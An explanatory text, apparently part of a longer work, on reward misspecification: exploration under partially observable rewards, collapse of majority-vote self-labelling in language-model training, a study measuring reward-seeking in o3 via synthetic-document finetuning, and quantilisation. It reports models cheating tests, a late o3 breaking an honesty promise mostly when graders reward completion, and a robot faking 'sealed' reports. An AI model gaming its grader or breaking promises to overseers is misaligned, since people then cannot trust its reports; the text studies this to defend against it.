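Sometimes the learner must act to get a trustworthy observation. A *monitored Markov decision process* describes this case by adding a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step, the monitor shows the learner either the true reward from the environment or nothing. The learner tries to maximise the sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including environment rewards it doesn't see. For the repair robot, the monitor could be an inspector who runs a pressure test on request, for a fee.

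*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor. A small coin lies at the left end, close to where the learner starts, and a large coin lies at the right end. A button turns monitoring on, which lets the learner see what the coins are worth but subtracts 1 from its reward at each step. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, but the learner can discover this only by first accepting the penalty to see the rewards.

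Many exploration methods rely on *optimism*. They assign a high value to anything uncertain and lower it when the learner sees a disappointing reward. If rewards are always visible, this works in the corridor. The learner takes the small coin, sees that it is worth little, and tries the other end. If monitoring is off, it sees nothing. Suppose it starts by valuing both coins at 20:

| Plan | Optimistic value | Reveals the coin's value? |
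|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin without monitoring | 20, soon | No |
| Take the right coin without monitoring | 20, later | No |
| Press the button, then take the right coin | 20, later, minus the cost | Yes |

The learner chooses the first plan, learns nothing from it, and so chooses it again every time.

Adding informative rewards along the way doesn't necessarily help. If every empty cell has a visible penalty that shrinks towards the large coin, the optimistic learner still prefers the small coin, because taking it ends the penalties sooner. *Posterior sampling*, which picks one plausible task at random and acts as if it were the true one, can also fail. The learner treats the rewards in that task as known, so it has no reason to give up reward to observe them.

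### Exploring without optimism

Parisi and colleagues' solution is to separate exploration from the estimated rewards. Their algorithm counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state, and treats "take the coin with monitoring on" and "take the coin with monitoring off" as different cases. At each step t:

1. It finds the case with the lowest count, N.
2. It calculates log t / N.
3. If the result is above a fixed threshold, the learner heads for that case. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best.

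With a threshold of 1, the learner explores after 1,000 steps if it has tried any case fewer than seven times. After a million steps, this number is only 14. The learner therefore never completely stops exploring, but it spends a growing share of its time on the best policy it has found. Parisi and colleagues prove that the learner converges to an optimal policy if it can reach every case and can see every reward under some circumstances. In their experiments on small tasks, the algorithm outperformed existing exploration methods.

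The algorithm spreads its exploration evenly over all cases, even those where the learner already knows the reward. A year later, Kazemipour and colleagues introduced an algorithm that keeps separate estimates of the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the effects of actions. Each estimate gets a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations. For the environment's rewards, N includes only the times the learner saw the reward. A reward seen four times therefore gets a bonus five times as large as one seen 100 times, regardless of how often the learner collected either without seeing it.

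This algorithm converged faster than its predecessor in more than four dozen benchmarks, and faster still when given a model of the monitor in advance. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first bound on the number of samples needed in such tasks, whereas the earlier guarantee was only asymptotic.

A designer may be able to add sensors instead of paying for observations, but choosing them well can be hard. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every task, whether a limited number of distinct observations is enough to reach a given level of performance. The problem becomes solvable if the learner has no memory.

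### Rewards that nobody can ever observe

Optimism causes a different problem when a reward is never visible. The count of observations stays at zero, so the learner keeps returning to a case whose reward it can never learn. To avoid this, Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm assumes that any reward it has never seen has the lowest possible value.

Such caution might lead the learner to avoid a reward that can be observed, but only with difficulty. To prevent this, the algorithm alternates between trying to see rewards it has not yet seen and acting on its cautious estimates.

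Suppose the learner can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it can never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The two possible tasks give identical observations, so the learner plans for the worse one and takes the gold. This *minimax* policy guarantees the best result in the worst case, but the learner misses the treasure if there is any. A company that followed the same rule would send its robot to pipes it can inspect and not to those behind the wall.

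### Trusted labels for a fifth of the problems

In language-model training, the trusted observation is often a correct answer that someone has to pay for. To avoid the cost, some developers let the model create its own labels. The model answers each question several times, and answers that match the most common one get a reward. The proxy objective is then agreement with the model's own answers, which matches the intended objective only as long as the most common answer is correct.

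Rewarding answers that match the majority can work well at first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because when the majority answer is wrong, most of the other answers are usually wrong too, and they correctly get no reward. But the errors can reinforce themselves. In a majority-vote run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

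Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, confirmed that wrong labels cause the collapse. When they removed the questions with wrong majority answers from training, performance remained stable. They then asked which wrong labels are most worth correcting, given a limited budget. Their measure, the *corrective advantage gap*, compares the advantages that GRPO would give with the correct label and with the majority label:

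gap = √(sum over the group of (correct advantage − majority advantage)²).

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and five answers agree on the same wrong result. The gap depends on how many of the other three answers are correct:

| Correct answers among the other three | Gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 5.66 |

When the majority answer is wrong, the right label stops the model from learning a mistake and, if some answers are correct, also lets the model reinforce them. The gap is zero when the majority answer is right, so there is no reason to obtain the label in that case.

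In Gupta and Joshi's experiments with three Qwen3 models on mathematics, correcting the questions with the largest gaps gave the best results. They report that targeted labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse. With the same budget, choosing questions at random or by the spread of the model's answers did not.

This comparison gave the targeted method an unfair advantage, because calculating the gap requires the correct answer. Wang and colleagues therefore developed CARE, which predicts the gap before buying any label. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using signals such as the model's internal activations and the distribution and lengths of its answers. CARE keeps the majority labels that look most reliable. For the remaining questions, a second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, and so how large the gap is likely to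 be. CARE buys labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps and drops the others from training. It also trains the classifiers on the purchased labels.

With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat majority voting in mathematics and logic, and came much closer to the results of training with every correct answer. Targeting the labels may be why so few were enough. By comparison, preventing the collapse caused by an exploitable error required a trusted checker on every second training step, although those experiments used a different kind of faulty reward.

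For the repair robot, a similar method would send the inspector to the repairs where a wrong report would mislead training most. The company would still need a separate random sample to estimate a and b, because the targeted repairs would contain too many errors.

Other kinds of outside evidence can work too. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepted the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean could verify it. Its average score over nine benchmarks was almost the same as with correct labels (35.40 against 35.56 for one model). In another study, a weak verifier improved on majority voting when its verdicts only adjusted the weight of each vote, but did harm when they decided which answers to discard. Methods without outside evidence delayed the collapse, but couldn't correct a majority that was consistently wrong.

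### Testing which objective a model has learned

A designer may also want to know which objective a finished model has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study *reward-seeking*, which they define by how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. (A grader is a detector that scores the model's outputs.)

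Reward-seeking differs from exploiting a faulty reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could write a program that cheats to pass its tests, but writes an honest one because it expects the grader to notice the cheating. The model behaves as intended, but only because of what it expects the grader to reward. By contrast, the boat that circled in the lagoon exploited its reward without having any concept of a grader.

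Telling a model that its grader and its users want different things may not show whose preferences it follows, because a capable model may not believe the claim or may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as true. The documents describe what the grader and others prefer, but not how AI models respond, so the model can't imitate a described behaviour.

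Their first version changed beliefs about only one party, and it failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model with opposite beliefs:

- Copy 1 learns that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the other.
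- Copy 2 learns the reverse.

If both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking, because serving the users would have required the opposite choices. A company could test its robot similarly, using black and grey sealant that work equally well. One copy of the robot would learn that the sensor favours black and customers prefer grey, and the other would learn the reverse.

Højmark and colleagues measure the difference between the copies in log-odds:

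gap = logit(rate in copy 1) − logit(rate in copy 2), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The rate is how often each copy uses the style the grader prefers in copy 1. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference. Log-odds are useful because a rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.

They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

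### Results from o3 and Olmo

Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed little. This suggests that training made the models more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to the content of the documents in general.

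In another experiment, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents now concerned honesty instead of coding style:

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

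The documents show that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. They didn't make it less honest, since it already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any.

A separate experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

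The results apply only to the kinds of tasks tested, which were mostly coding. The trend in o3 was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The documents about different parties may also differ in ways the researchers didn't notice. In some tasks, the models seldom recalled the new beliefs.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the model and its training differed from o3's, so it doesn't refute the original finding. It suggests, though, that RLVR doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

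### Why varied training may not separate the objectives

A common remedy for a wrong objective is to train in more varied situations. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right end of the level. Moving the coin around separates these two objectives, but it doesn't separate "collect the coin" from "do whatever the grader rewards", since the latter earns full reward wherever the coin is. Training doesn't select against reward-seeking if the model predicts the grader correctly.

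Varied training could even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first.

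A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a habit that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, and each training step makes every strategy that earns a reward 1% stronger. After 1,000 steps in a single environment, the habit is still 1,000 times as strong, because both have grown equally. If the same 1,000 steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit grows for only 100 steps and becomes 2.7 times as strong. Reward-seeking grows for all 1,000 steps and becomes about 21,000 times as strong, which makes it nearly eight times as strong as each habit.

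The rise of reward-seeking in o3 fits this prediction but doesn't show that variety caused it. Varied training situations separate the objectives only if the detector is wrong about the event in some of them and the reward in those situations comes from a trusted check of the event.

### Choosing at random among good options

If no separating evidence is available, the designer can still limit the damage by making the learner pursue the observed reward less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues analyse one way to do this, *quantilisation*. The learner visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there.

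Consider again the ten sites with observed rewards of 0.1 to 1.0, where sites 1 and 10 may have swapped rewards. With a threshold of 0.55, the learner chooses among sites 6 to 10:

| Strategy | Average true reward if no site is corrupt | Average true reward if sites 1 and 10 are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Go to site 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Choose at random among sites 6 to 10 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

With quantilisation, the learner loses 0.2 per step if the reports are right and gains 0.52 if they are wrong. Unlike the loss from an inspection, this loss continues for as long as the learner uses the method.

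The general guarantee relies on the earlier assumptions that high rewards are plentiful and that at most q of the S states are corrupt:

1. At least (1 − δ)S states have an observed reward of δ or more.
2. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. The others have a true reward of at least δ.
3. The learner's average true reward is therefore at least δ × (1 − q/[(1 − δ)S]).
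4. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/S), which guarantees an average of at least (1 − √(q/S))².

Since rewards are at most 1, regret per step is at most 1 minus this amount:

| Share of states that may be corrupt | Best threshold | Guaranteed average reward | Greatest regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Choosing at random helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a reward-maximising learner prefers. If corruption were spread randomly across states, choosing at random would bring no benefit.

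The usual ways of adding randomness to a learner's actions don't give the same protection as quantilising. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A learner that occasionally takes a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising learner chooses between the two states instead of among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of picking the good one.

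In most tasks the learner can't stay in one state, so it has to choose among policies. Choosing at random among all policies with a high observed reward could fail, because many of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' general version therefore selects policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, and favours those whose rewards come from many states. They consider this version impractical because it requires estimating the value of every policy, and they leave a practical approximation to future work.

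The repair robot could also have too many corrupt states for the method to work well. Suppose it can get a "sealed" report by repairing the leak, capping the sensor, blowing the gas away with a fan, shutting the supply valve or using a plug that soon fails. If each counts as one state, choosing among them at random leads to a real repair only one time in five.
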